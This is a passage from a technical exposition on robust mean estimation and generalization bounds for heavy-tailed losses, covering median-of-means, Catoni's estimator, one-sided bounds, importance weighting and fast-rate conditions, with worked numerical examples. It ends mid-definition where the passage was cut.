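Devroye and colleagues show that, even when the variance is known, no estimator keeps a sub-Gaussian margin once δ falls below roughly exp(−5L²n), where L is the constant in the margin. With 10,000 cases, this limit on δ has no practical effect.

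### One estimate for several failure probabilities

All three estimators depend on δ. Median-of-means uses 56 blocks for δ = 0.001 and 111 for δ = 0.000001, so a report that quotes both levels would contain two different estimates of the same average. Devroye and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the evaluator assumes only a finite variance, because no single estimate then has a sub-Gaussian margin, in terms of the true σ, over a nontrivial range of δ.

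Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified proof that uses Poisson counts. Once the total count in the sample is known, its spread over the n cases gives no further information about the mean. The proof compares two systems, one with an expected total of 1 and one with an expected total of c, where c is large. In the second, a total of exactly c is fairly common, so an estimator that is accurate at moderately small δ must usually return something close to c/n when that total occurs. In the first, a total of c has probability about 1/(e·c!), and the same estimate is then far too high. A sub-Gaussian margin would allow so large an error only with a probability of the order of exp(−c²/K), for some constant K. For large c this is much smaller than 1/c!, so the estimator cannot be accurate in the second system and also have a sub-Gaussian margin in the first.

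The proof depends on the two systems having very different variances. If the evaluator knows the variance to within a constant factor, a single estimate can work for every δ down to about exp(−n/2). Devroye and colleagues build it from confidence intervals, one for each failure probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They start with the smallest failure probability, which has the widest interval, and add narrower intervals as long as all of them share a common point. The estimate is the midpoint of the part they share. With high probability, every interval above a certain width contains the true average. Both the true average and the estimate then lie in the narrowest of these intervals, so the error is at most its width.

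In the running example, the evaluator knows only an upper limit on σ, but the construction still works if the margins use that limit in place of σ. With Catoni's intervals, the combined estimate has a margin of about $8.20 at δ = 0.001 and $11 at δ = 0.000001.

Catoni's simpler option is to set α = √(2/(nσ²)) for every δ. The margin is then about (1 + ln(2/δ))·σ/√(2n), which grows with ln(1/δ) instead of its square root. It is $6.10 at δ = 0.001 and $11 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The simpler method is therefore at least as good for the failure probabilities an evaluator is likely to quote.

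If the loss has a bounded third moment, median-of-means can use a number of blocks proportional to √n, regardless of δ, and still keep a sub-Gaussian margin for all δ down to about exp(−c√n), where c is a positive constant.

### When the variance is unknown

An evaluator with no known upper bound on σ cannot state a margin in dollars, but may still want an estimate that would be accurate if σ turned out to be small. Catoni's first solution is to try a grid of guesses for σ, from $1 to $10,000 in steps of 5%. The evaluator divides δ among the guesses and computes an interval for each. They then intersect the intervals, starting with the one for the largest guess and continuing as long as they all share a point, and report the midpoint of what remains. If the true σ is $100, the error is at most about $10.70, which is about 2.7 times the bound of $3.90 when σ is known.

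Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, remove this cost for large samples. Their estimator has an error of at most

σ·(1 + o(1))·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n)

for every distribution with a finite variance, without using σ. The term o(1) tends to zero as δ and ln(1/δ)/n do. Earlier methods with the same constant needed to know the variance or to assume a finite fourth moment. The difference matters for losses with a Pareto tail index between 2 and 4, which have a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. The procedure has three steps:

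1. Compute a median-of-means estimate κ from ln(1/δ) blocks.
2. Give each loss a discard fraction min(a(ℓᵢ − κ)², 1), and choose a so that these fractions add up to ln(1/δ)/3.
3. Report κ + (1/n)·Σ(ℓᵢ − κ)·(1 − discard fraction of ℓᵢ).

At δ = 0.001 the fractions add up to 2.3 episodes, so the estimator discards very little. The factor of 1/3 comes from rare events. The number of times a rare event occurs in a sample is approximately Poisson, a distribution skewed towards high counts. With an expected count of λ, the counts whose probability is at least about δ are centred around λ + ln(1/δ)/3 rather than λ, so the estimator has to subtract the difference. If 100 of 10,000 losses are $1,000 and the rest are zero, the plain average is $10 and Lee and Valiant's estimate is about $9.77.

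If the o(1) term were zero, the error bound in the running example would be $3.72 for σ = $100 and $0.74 for σ = $20. But the theorem does not say how large this term is at n = 10,000, so it gives no error bound in dollars. Gupta and colleagues note that removing the need to know σ makes the term larger. They prove that the extra factor is 1 + O(ln(1/δ)/n) for their own variant of Catoni's estimator when the variance is known. They list as an open question whether any estimator attains the sharp constant when n is only a fixed multiple of ln(1/δ).

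Other researchers have studied how far the constant can be improved and under which assumptions. *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants* (2022) notes that the constant doesn't affect the rate of convergence but is crucial to how many cases an evaluator must collect. Gupta and colleagues show that Catoni's estimator can beat the Gaussian benchmark by a constant factor when enough of the variance comes from large deviations. When nearly all of it comes from small deviations, clipping at a low threshold and averaging comes close to the benchmark. *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (Dang, 2023) examines whether an estimator can exploit favourable features of a distribution that aren't specified in advance. Median-of-means is optimal up to a constant factor under Dang's proposed standard, neighborhood optimality. It is an open question whether another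 estimator can remove that factor.

An evaluator who knows an upper limit on the kurtosis can estimate σ reliably and so state a margin. For samples of at least 1,000, Catoni suggests a limit of 6n/1,000 as a rule of thumb, which is 60 for 10,000 episodes. He calculates that the margins are then almost as good as for Gaussian losses, down to failure probabilities of about 10⁻¹⁰. The rule is a guide to how large a limit the method can tolerate, and the evaluator still has to justify that the true kurtosis is below it. Using the sample variance in his first estimator worked well in Catoni's simulations, but he says that it has no mathematical justification.

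### Choosing an estimator

If the evaluator can justify an upper bound on σ, Catoni's estimator has the smallest proven margin. Median-of-means with a few large blocks is easier to explain, and its margin of $9.40 may be good enough. Catoni's estimator with the fixed scale is the simplest option for handling several values of δ at once. The plain average becomes acceptable under a stronger assumption. For example, if the kurtosis is at most 1,000, another of Catoni's bounds reduces the average's margin from $31.60 to about $7.50.

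The trimmed mean is the natural choice when some records may be wrong. A single false entry can move the plain average by any amount, but Lugosi and Mendelson report that the trimmed mean tolerates even deliberate corruption of part of the data. No method can remove the effect of corruption entirely. Gupta and colleagues put the smallest possible error at about σ√(2ε) when a fraction ε of an unlimited sample is corrupt. With σ = $100, this is about $4.50 if one record in 1,000 is corrupt and $14 if one in 100 is.

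A frequent mistake is to quote one of these estimates without its margin. Suppose a system loses $1,414 in one episode out of 200 and nothing otherwise. Its mean squared loss is 10,000 and its true average loss is $7.07. Only about 25 of the 5,000 episodes in each half of the sample have a loss, so the trimmed mean's upper threshold is almost certainly zero, and so is the estimate. An estimate of "$0, give or take $38" is correct because the range includes $7.07, but a reader who sees only "$0" would not know that any losses occurred. Median-of-means also tends to underestimate the average when losses are rare and large.

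The guarantee also fails if the evaluator adjusts the method after seeing the results. For example, the median-of-means estimate depends on how the episodes are divided into blocks. If someone tries many divisions and reports the lowest estimate, the error bound may fail with probability greater than δ. The evaluator should choose the blocks, the scale and δ before looking at the losses.

These estimators are most dangerous when the assumed limit on the mean squared loss is false, because they reduce the effect of the large losses that would show this. The system with the rare $100 million loss, for example, has a true average loss of about $1,050. If a sample contains one such loss, its plain average is about $10,050, which is an obvious warning sign. Catoni's estimator, set for σ = $100, counts that loss as about $52,000 and gives an estimate of $55, with a margin of $3.90. A single loss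 above about $316,000 is enough to reject the limit at the 0.001 level, so the evaluator should check the largest losses before computing a robust estimate, and should not issue the guarantee if they fail the check.

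## Bounding the true loss from above with the plain average

An evaluator deciding whether to deploy a system usually needs only an upper limit on its true average loss R. The plain average is much better for this purpose than one would expect from its two-sided margin of $31.60. That margin is wide because one enormous loss can push the sample average far above R, but this only makes the upper limit too high, which is the safer error. A single loss cannot pull the average far below R, because a non-negative loss is at most R below its mean and so lowers an average of n losses by at most R/n. A large shortfall therefore requires many low losses in the same sample.

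For a Pareto loss with tail index 3 and a mean of $86.60, the average of 10,000 losses is far more likely to be at least $10 too high than at least $10 too low. It is $10 too high if one of the losses exceeds about $100,000, which happens in about two samples in a million. The mean squared loss is exactly 10,000, so the probability that the average is at least $10 too low is below 2 × 10⁻²².

### The proof for a limited mean squared loss

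Let m₂ be an upper limit on the mean squared loss E[ℓ²]. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(2·m₂·ln(1/δ)/n)

In the running example the margin is $3.72. If the 10,000 recorded losses average $80, the evaluator can report that the true average is at most $83.72, with a failure probability of 0.001.

The proof needs one inequality, which holds for every x ≥ 0:

e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2

The two sides are equal at x = 0, and the right side minus the left has the derivative x − 1 + e⁻ˣ, which is never negative. Put x = λℓ for some λ > 0 and take expected values. Since 1 + y is at most eʸ for every y,

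E[exp(−λℓ)] ≤ 1 − λR + λ²m₂/2 ≤ exp(−λR + λ²m₂/2)

Unlike in Hoeffding's proof, the exponent is negative, so exp(−λℓ) never exceeds 1 and its expected value is finite however heavy the tail. Markov's inequality, applied to the product of exp(−λℓᵢ) over the n independent cases, gives

P(R̂ ≤ R − t) ≤ exp(−nλt + nλ²m₂/2)

The best choice is λ = t/m₂, which makes the right side exp(−nt²/(2m₂)). Setting this equal to δ gives the margin.

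The $3.72 margin is close to the smallest possible. Under this assumption, any valid method must report at least $2.63 on a sample of 10,000 zeros, and $3.72 is √2 times that. Catoni's estimator has the same one-sided margin when σ is at most $100, so it improves the upper bound only if the evaluator can justify a smaller σ. Median-of-means has a larger margin, about $11.70 with the required 49 blocks, under the one-sided bound that Eshima, Esposito and Paudice prove in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*.

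The plain average occasionally gives an upper limit that is far too high. For the earlier system, whose true average loss is three cents, a sample that contains one of the rare $316,000 losses gives an upper limit of about $35.

The losses must be independent, but they need not be identically distributed. For example, a test suite may contain a fixed number of episodes from each of several scenarios. In that case, m₂ can be an upper limit on the average of the episodes' mean squared losses. Losses can also be negative if they have a known minimum. If an episode can earn up to $50, the evaluator adds $50 to every loss before applying the bound. The root mean square is then at most $150 instead of $100, and the margin is $5.58.

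The limit m₂ must still come from outside the sample. For the system with the rare $100 million loss and a true average of about $1,050, an evaluator who used the sample's own mean squared loss as m₂ would usually report an upper limit of about $52.

### Losses with infinite variance

Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, requires only a limit mₚ on the p-th moment, for some p above 1 and at most 2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

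R ≤ R̂ + mₚ^(1/p) · (p/(p − 1) · ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

For p = 2 this is the bound already proved. The general proof uses e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + xᵖ/p instead. The derivative of the difference is xᵖ⁻¹ − 1 + e⁻ˣ. This is never negative, because xᵖ⁻¹ is at least x when x is at most 1, and at least 1 when x is larger. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

A Pareto loss with tail index 1.8 and a smallest value of $30.28 has infinite variance, but its moment of order 1.5 is 1,000. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.001, the one-sided margin is $12.75, while the true average is about $68. A two-sided margin for the plain average under the same assumption is on the order of $460. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the one-sided margin to about $16 and the two-sided margin to about $46,000.

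The margin shrinks more slowly than before as data accumulate. At p = 1.5 it is proportional to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases instead of four times as many. This is the best possible rate under the assumption.

### Extending the bound to a whole class

If the evaluator chooses among N predictors using the same data, adding up the failure probabilities replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ). For 1,000 predictors, the margin rises only from $3.72 to $5.26.

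For infinite classes, Eshima and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·𝓡 + mₚ^(1/p) · (p/(p − 1) · ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

where 𝓡 is the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses and mₚ limits the p-th moment of every predictor's loss. In the running example the last term is again $3.72. The corresponding term from McDiarmid's inequality is $1,860 with a ceiling of $100,000, and without a ceiling that inequality gives nothing.

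The proof studies the largest gap in the class, f = max over h of (R(h) − R̂(h)). Unlike McDiarmid's inequality, the proof by Eshima and colleagues needs to control only how much f can rise when one case changes. Let h* be the predictor that would have the largest gap if the k-th loss were zero. Compared with a zero loss, the actual k-th case lowers the gap of h* by ℓ(h*, zₖ)/n, and no replacement can raise f above its value at zero loss. Replacing the k-th case therefore raises f by at most ℓ(h*, zₖ)/n. Since h* depends only on the other cases, the p-th moment of ℓ(h*, zₖ)/n is at most mₚ/nᵖ. The bound doesn't need an envelope because only one predictor's loss matters at each step.

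To combine the n cases, Eshima and colleagues prove a new inequality for functions that are bounded above. They need it because f is not a sum of independent terms, whose exponential moment would be a product. The new inequality bounds ln E[exp(λf)] − λE[f] by the largest possible sum of n similar quantities, each computed with one case random and the others fixed. The inequality for e⁻ˣ then bounds each of these quantities.

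The moment limit does not guarantee that 𝓡 is small, or even finite. The earlier class has one predictor per interval, with loss 1/√q on an interval of length q and zero elsewhere, so every predictor has a mean squared loss of 1. The class has infinite Rademacher complexity because it contains arbitrarily short intervals around any observed case. The bound is useless for this class, although a valid one-sided bound exists.

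### Two-sided bounds from moments alone

Exponentially small failure probabilities depend on the lower limit of zero as well as on the moments. Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments*, extend McDiarmid's inequality using moments alone. Let Hᵢ be a limit on how much f changes when case i is replaced. This limit may depend on the two cases involved and may be unbounded, provided that its p-th moment is finite. For p ≥ 2, the probability that f is more than y from its expected value, in either direction, is at most of the order of

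ΣE[Hᵢᵖ]/yᵖ + exp(−y²/ΣE[Hᵢ²])

The exponential term dominates for moderate deviations and the first term for large ones. The first term shrinks only like a power of y because a single extreme case can cause the whole deviation.

Lei and colleagues apply this to learning algorithms through stability, which measures how much replacing one training case changes the learned predictor's losses. Their margin contains a term proportional to √(log(1/δ)) and another proportional to δ^(−1/p). For p = 3, reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.000001 multiplies the first term by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

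They also simulated ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, with heavy-tailed noise. For each y, they computed the ratio of the probability that the gap between true and sample average loss exceeds y to the probability that it exceeds 1.5y. As y increases, this ratio grows without limit for a Gaussian but settles at 1.5ᵖ for a tail that falls like y⁻ᵖ. The simulated ratio first grew and then levelled off, as the two terms predict.

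Eshima and colleagues compared their bound with a related two-sided theorem by Lei and colleagues for p between 1 and 2. For the plain average of non-negative losses, the two-sided theorem gives a larger failure probability than Eshima and colleagues' bound at every margin.

Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, extend McDiarmid's inequality to cases where replacing one case usually changes f only slightly but occasionally changes it a lot. In the simplified form of their theorem, the probability of a larger change must shrink exponentially with the sample size. A rare loss whose probability stays fixed as the sample grows violates this condition.

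### Relative deviation bounds for error rates

An older route to one-sided bounds begins with 0–1 losses. An error rate R(h) has a standard deviation of at most √(R(h)/n) in a sample of n cases, so a bound for accurate classifiers should be tighter than one for poor classifiers. Relative deviation bounds have this property. Let S be the expected number of different patterns of right and wrong answers that the class can produce on 2n cases, and let c = (ln S + ln(4/δ))/n. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

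R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2√(c·R(h))

Solving for R(h) gives a limit that the evaluator can compute:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2√(c·R̂(h)) + 4c

For example, suppose each classifier makes errors exactly on some interval of a line. With n = 10,000, S is about 200 million and c is about 0.0027. A classifier's error rate in the sample can be lower than its true error rate by at most 5.2 percentage points if the true rate is 25%, and by at most 1.05 points if the true rate is 1%. If a classifier makes no errors in the sample, its true error rate is at most 1.1%, and this limit shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

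The same bound applies to the interval class, whose Rademacher complexity is infinite. For an interval of length q containing a fraction q̂ of the sample, the predictor's true average loss is √q and its sample average is q̂/√q. The true average exceeds the sample average by (q − q̂)/√q, which is at most 2√c, or about 0.105, for every interval at once.

The proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, n, so that it only has to deal with two finite samples. If a predictor's true error rate, R(h), is far above its rate in the first sample, its rate in the second will probably be higher too. This step needs the second sample's error rate to be at least R(h) with a probability above 1/4. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri report that Vapnik's proof and several later ones relied on this fact about the binomial distribution before anyone had proved it. Greenberg and Mohri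 proved it in 2013 for R(h) above 1/n. The constant 1/4 cannot be larger, because with two cases and R(h) just above 1/2, the sample's error rate reaches R(h) only if both cases are errors, which has a probability just above 1/4.

Earlier proofs also divided by √R(h) without handling predictors whose error rate is zero. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri add a small positive constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

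### From error rates to unbounded losses

Whether a loss exceeds a threshold t is a 0–1 quantity, and the average of a non-negative loss is the integral, over all thresholds, of the probability of exceeding them. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri use these two facts to extend the bound to unbounded losses. They apply the relative deviation bound to all events of the form "the loss of h exceeds t", for every predictor h and every threshold t at once. Let S now count the patterns that these events can produce, and let ε = 2√c. Then, writing P̂ for the observed frequency,

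P(ℓ > t) − P̂(ℓ > t) ≤ ε·√P(ℓ > t)

Integrating both sides over t gives

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ ε · ∫√P(ℓ > t) dt

The relative bound allows less error at higher thresholds, where exceedances are rarer. An ordinary uniform bound would not work here because it would allow the same error at every threshold, and integrating that error over an unlimited range would give infinity.

If the loss has a finite moment of some order α above 2, the integral is finite. It is at most a constant times (E[ℓ^α])^(1/α), and for α = 3 the constant is about 1.31. For α = 2 the integral can diverge, because Markov's inequality only limits √P(ℓ > t) to √m₂/t. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri therefore stop using the relative bound at a high threshold. Above it they ignore the observed frequency, which can't be negative, and use the second moment to limit the integral of P(ℓ > t) itself. This costs a logarithmic factor:

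R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε·√m₂·(1/2 + √(1 + ln(1/ε)/2))

In the running example, the margin for one fixed predictor is about $17, over four times the $3.72 from the direct proof. For a class with pseudo-dimension 10 (the VC dimension of the threshold events), it is about $36. The method is most useful for classes like the interval predictors, whose threshold events are simple even though their losses are unbounded.

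Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri also prove a bound in the other direction, where the sample's mean squared loss replaces m₂. An extreme loss in the sample then raises the average and widens the margin.

Vapnik had already published the upper bounds, up to constant factors, but Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri found that his proofs do not establish them. In his 1998 book, one step replaces an integral with another that covers only part of the range, so the conclusion does not follow from the assumption. A later book uses Lagrange multipliers without justifying several steps, and Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri could not complete the argument. They instead prove the bounds with Hölder's inequality for α at most 2 and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for α above 2. Anyone who relied on Vapnik's bounds should cite the corrected proofs and check the constants.

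Counting exact patterns can exaggerate the size of a class, because two predictors whose losses differ by a cent may produce different patterns. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (Cortes, Mohri and Suresh, 2020) compares the probability that the loss exceeds t with the observed frequency of losses above t − ρ, where ρ is a tolerance the evaluator chooses. A covering number can then replace S. It is the number of predictors needed to approximate every predictor's losses on the sample to within ρ/2. The final margin increases by ρ. With ρ = $1, the evaluator adds a dollar to it and ignores differences of up to 50 cents between predictors.

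### Limits on the ratio of moments

A single limit on the mean squared loss has to cover the worst predictor in a class, and it then gives the same wide margin to the best. Vapnik's alternative limits the size of large losses relative to the average. For some p > 1 and a known constant τ, every predictor must satisfy

(E[ℓᵖ])^(1/p) ≤ τ·R(h)

The ratio has no units and is never below 1. At p = 2 its square is 1 + (σ/R)², so bounding the ratio amounts to the limit on the coefficient of variation, σ/R, discussed earlier.

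Substituting τ·R(h) for the root of the moment turns an additive margin into a multiplicative one. For one fixed predictor and p = 2, the direct bound becomes R ≤ R̂ + τR·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n), and therefore

R ≤ R̂ / (1 − τ·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n))

provided that the denominator is positive. The same substitution in the relative deviation bound covers a whole class. The table applies the formula for one predictor with δ = 0.001.

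| Loss | Ratio at p = 2 | Upper limit with 10,000 cases, as a multiple of the sample average | Cases needed before the limit is finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 3 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 19 |
| Exponential | 1.41 | 1.06 | 28 |
| Square of a Gaussian error | 1.73 | 1.07 | 42 |
| Fixed loss in 1 case out of 100 | 10 | 1.59 | about 1,400 |
| Fixed loss in 1 case out of 1,000 | 31.6 | none | about 13,800 |
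| Fixed loss in 1 case out of 100,000 | 316 | none | about 1.4 million |

The condition suits squared error well. If prediction errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the ratio is √3 however accurate the predictor is, so one value of τ covers a class of predictors whose losses differ greatly in scale. The condition works poorly for rare losses, because a fixed loss that occurs with probability q has a ratio of 1/√q at p = 2, whatever its size. For q = 1 in 100,000 the ratio is about 316, and the formula gives no upper bound until there are about 1.4 million cases, twice the number needed to observe the loss at least once with probability 0.999. The ratio is also large for accurate classifiers, at about 32 for an error rate of 0.1%.

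A small τ is a strong assumption about rare losses. If τ = 5 at p = 2, any event that supplies half of the average loss must occur in at least 1% of cases, so the evaluator has already assumed that rarer disasters don't dominate the average. This is also why the formula gives an upper limit of zero when every recorded loss is zero. At p = 2, a loss with a ratio of at most τ is either always zero or positive in at least 1/τ² of cases, and a large enough sample would almost certainly contain a positive one.

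### Importance weighting

The one-sided bound suits importance weighting, because an evaluator who knows both populations can calculate the moment limit. Suppose the evaluator wants a classifier's error rate in population P but has cases from population Q, and so counts each error as its importance weight w. The weighted losses are non-negative, their true average is the error rate in P, and their p-th moment is at most E[wᵖ] under Q. The bound therefore applies even if the weights are unbounded.

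For the earlier pair of Gaussian populations with equal means and σ_Q = 0.75σ_P, the second moment of the weights is about 1.59. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.001, the error rate in P is at most the weighted sample error rate plus 4.7 percentage points. If σ_Q = 0.6σ_P, the second moment is infinite, but the moment of order 1.5 is about 2.32, and Aminian's bound gives a margin of about 22 percentage points.

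For a classifier chosen from a class, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove guarantees that allow unbounded weights when the second moment is finite. They relate this condition to the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart the two populations are. With a second moment of 1.59 and weighted losses of pseudo-dimension 10, the relative deviation bound above gives a margin of about 45 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 6.6 points for a million.

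Weighting cannot make up for cases missing from the sample. Suppose one kind of case makes up 10% of P but only 1 in 100,000 of Q. Each such case has a weight of 10,000, and about 90% of samples of size 10,000 contain none. On such a sample, a classifier that fails on every case of this kind can have a weighted error rate of zero and a true error rate of 10%. The second moment of the weights is at least 1,000, so the margin exceeds 100 percentage points and the bound holds but is vacuous.

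When scores are rewards instead of losses, the useful bound is a lower limit. Thomas and colleagues wanted one for the average return of a new policy, with each return between 0 and 1. A few huge weights can make the weighted average return far too high, which is dangerous because it overstates how good the policy is. An evaluator can avoid this by treating 1 minus the return as the loss. If the old policy can produce every episode that the new one can, the weights have an average of 1, so the new policy's average return is 1 minus its average weighted loss. An upper limit on that loss therefore gives a lower limit on the return.

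The second moment of the weight still has to be small, and it can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Suppose the ratio for each step has a second moment of at most 1.1, whatever happened in earlier steps. Over 20 steps, the second moment of the weight is at most 6.7, and 10,000 episodes give a margin of about 0.10 on the return. If the limit for each step is 1.5 instead, the second moment of the weight may be as high as 3,300. The margin is then about 2.1, and reducing it to 0.10 would take about 4.6 million episodes.

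## How fast the error falls when only low moments are finite

Some losses have a finite average but an infinite variance, such as the earlier Pareto loss with tail index 1.8. For these, an evaluator can at best assume a limit mₚ on the p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2. The smallest possible two-sided error in estimating one average is then of the order of

(ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

The exponent is 1/2 at p = 2, which gives the usual 1/√n rate, and it falls to zero as p approaches 1. Choosing a predictor can be easier than these rates suggest, because the choice depends only on differences between losses.

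### Median-of-means with an infinite variance

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, proved that median-of-means attains this rate. The proof for finite variance uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that a block average is rarely far off, and only that step has to change. Let Z be the average of a block of b non-negative losses. Then

E|Z − R|ᵖ ≤ 2mₚ/bᵖ⁻¹

The proof starts by subtracting an independent copy from each loss, which can only increase the p-th moment of the total error. Each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the differences partly cancel. For p up to 2, the p-th moment of their sum is at most the sum of their p-th moments, each of which is at most 2mₚ. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) uses a similar step for losses of either sign, with 2ᵖ in place of 2.

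By Markov's inequality, Z then misses R by more than (8mₚ)^(1/p)/b^((p−1)/p) with probability at most 1/4. The rest of the proof is unchanged. With 8·ln(1/δ) blocks, the error of the median is at most

(8mₚ)^(1/p) · (8·ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

For the Pareto loss, the moment of order 1.5 is 1,000. With 10,000 cases, the margin is about $71 at δ = 0.001 and $89 at δ = 0.000001, both more than the true average of $68. The plain average's margin shrinks with the same power of n, but its two-sided margin grows much faster as δ falls. Bubeck and colleagues give an example showing that a better proof could not remove this faster growth.

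The estimate does not depend on p or mₚ, so anyone who can justify bounds on several moments can compute the margin for each and report the smallest. For this Pareto loss, p = 1.6 gives a margin of $63.

A version of Catoni's estimator has a better constant. In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky get this version by replacing x²/2 in the two limits on the influence function with a multiple of |x|ᵖ. If E|ℓ − R|^1.5 is at most 1,000, as it is here, its margin is about $27. The plain average is still better when only an upper limit on the true average is needed, because its one-sided margin is $12.75.

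### The matching lower bound

Devroye and colleagues use the same pair of distributions as at finite variance, in which a value of c or −c occurs with probability q, about ln(1/δ)/n, and all other values are zero. The difference lies in how large c can be. A variance limit allows about σ/√q, while a limit on the p-th moment allows about (mₚ/q)^(1/p). On the all-zero sample, any estimate is wrong for one of the two distributions by at least

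cq ≈ mₚ^(1/p) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.001, c can be about $12,800 if the moment of order 1.5 is 1,000. The error is then $8.84, compared with $2.63 for a standard deviation of $100. If losses can't be negative, a system whose loss is always zero can replace the distribution with −c, which halves the lower bound on the error.

### What the exponent costs

The table shows how the amount of data needed depends on p. The last column is the smallest upper limit that a valid method can report after 10,000 episodes without a loss, if δ = 0.001 and mₚ^(1/p) = $100.

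| p | Exponent of 1/n | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to divide it by 10 | Smallest upper limit after 10,000 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times | $2.63 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | $8.84 |
| 1.25 | 1/5 | 32 times | 100,000 times | $23 |
| 1.1 | 1/11 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times | $52 |
| 1 | 0 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough | $100 |

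When p = 1, we assume only that the true average loss is at most $100. A sample of zeros can't lower that bound, because it can miss a rare loss that accounts for the whole $100. Each system's sample average still converges to its true average, but no single rate holds for all systems, so we can't know in advance how many episodes are enough.

The exponent also determines how long it takes to find the better of two options. Bubeck and colleagues study an experimenter who repeatedly chooses which option to try next. If the options' averages differ by Δ, their method tries the worse one a number of times proportional to Δ^(−p/(p−1)), apart from a logarithmic factor, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable. At p = 1.5, halving Δ multiplies the number of trials of the worse option by eight.

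### Why excess risk can fall faster than 1/√n

To choose well between two predictors, a learner doesn't need an accurate estimate of either one's average loss. Let h* be the best predictor in the class, and let L = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z) be the excess loss of another predictor h on one case. Its expected value r is the excess risk of h. ERM can prefer h to h* only if the sample average of L is zero or less, and by Chebyshev's inequality this has probability at most

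E[L²]/(n·r²)

If E[L²] stays the same as r shrinks, ERM can rule out only predictors whose excess risk is well above 1/√n. But predictors that are nearly as good as h* often have nearly the same losses, so E[L²] shrinks too. The Bernstein condition makes this precise. It requires constants B and β, with β between 0 and 1, such that every predictor in the class satisfies

E[L²] ≤ B·r^β

The probability of wrongly preferring h is then at most B/(n·r^(2−β)), which is small once r is well above n^(−1/(2−β)). This threshold for r is 1/n when β = 1.

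Regression with squared error shows that the losses themselves may have infinite variance. Suppose that each target equals h*(x) plus noise ξ, which has mean zero and variance at most s² at every input x. Suppose also that the predictions of h differ from those of h* by an amount d that never exceeds D in size. Then

L = d² − 2dξ

so r = E[d²], and E[L²] is at most (D² + 4s²)·r. The Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and B = D² + 4s².

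For example, D = 10 and s = 10 give B = 500. With 10,000 cases, a given predictor with excess risk 1 has lower empirical risk than h* with probability at most 5%. With 100,000 cases, the same bound holds for a predictor with excess risk 0.1. If the noise has a tail index of 3, every squared error has infinite variance, and the error in estimating any single predictor's risk falls only about as fast as n^(−1/3). Comparing two predictors avoids this slow rate because the large term ξ² appears in both losses and cancels.

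The condition fails when two predictors have almost the same average loss but very different losses on individual examples, because r is then close to zero while E[L²] is not.

### Extending fast rates to unbounded losses

*Fast learning rates with heavy-tailed losses* (Dinh, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studies ERM under a multi-scale Bernstein condition, which is weaker than the ordinary one. The class is split into finitely many parts, each with its own constants and its own best predictor for comparison. This allows predictors with different losses to tie exactly for the lowest risk, which the ordinary condition rules out. If the envelope has enough finite moments, the condition holds automatically for predictors much worse than the best, so it needs checking only for those close to the best.

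The number of moments needed is large. Let γ be the smallest exponent in the multi-scale condition, C a measure of the size of the class (roughly its number of parameters) and r the order of the envelope's highest finite moment (not the excess risk here). Dinh and colleagues prove that the excess risk falls like n^(−β) for any β below

(1 − 2√(C/r))/(2 − γ)

As r grows, this approaches the rate for bounded losses. But the exponent exceeds 1/2 only if r is above 16C/γ², so even the smallest class the theorem allows, with C = 1 and γ = 1, needs more than 16 finite moments. In the regression example, the noise would need more than 32, although the Chebyshev argument needed only two to compare one predictor with the best. The theorem therefore covers power-law tails only if they are quite thin. It also applies only above an unspecified sample size that depends on δ, so it gives no margin in dollars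 for 10,000 cases.

Dinh and colleagues apply their theorem to k-means clustering, which chooses k centres to minimize the average squared distance from each observation to its nearest centre. The observations may be unbounded, but their distribution must have enough finite moments and satisfy Pollard's regularity conditions.

Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, use separate conditions for the two tails of the excess loss. The central condition requires some η > 0 such that, for every predictor in the class,

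E[exp(−ηL)] ≤ 1

By Markov's inequality, the probability that h beats h* by more than A on a single case is then at most exp(−ηA). The condition puts no such limit on how badly h can do. In the regression example, the condition holds for Gaussian noise if η is at most 1/(2s²), but fails if the noise is heavy-tailed in both directions.

The central condition also holds for log loss with η = 1 if h* gives the true probabilities. Then exp(−L) is the probability h assigns to the outcome divided by the outcome's true probability, and the expected value of this ratio is at most 1.

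Under the central condition, standard arguments limit a quantity that Grünwald and Mehta call the annealed excess risk,

−(1/η)·ln E[exp(−ηL)]

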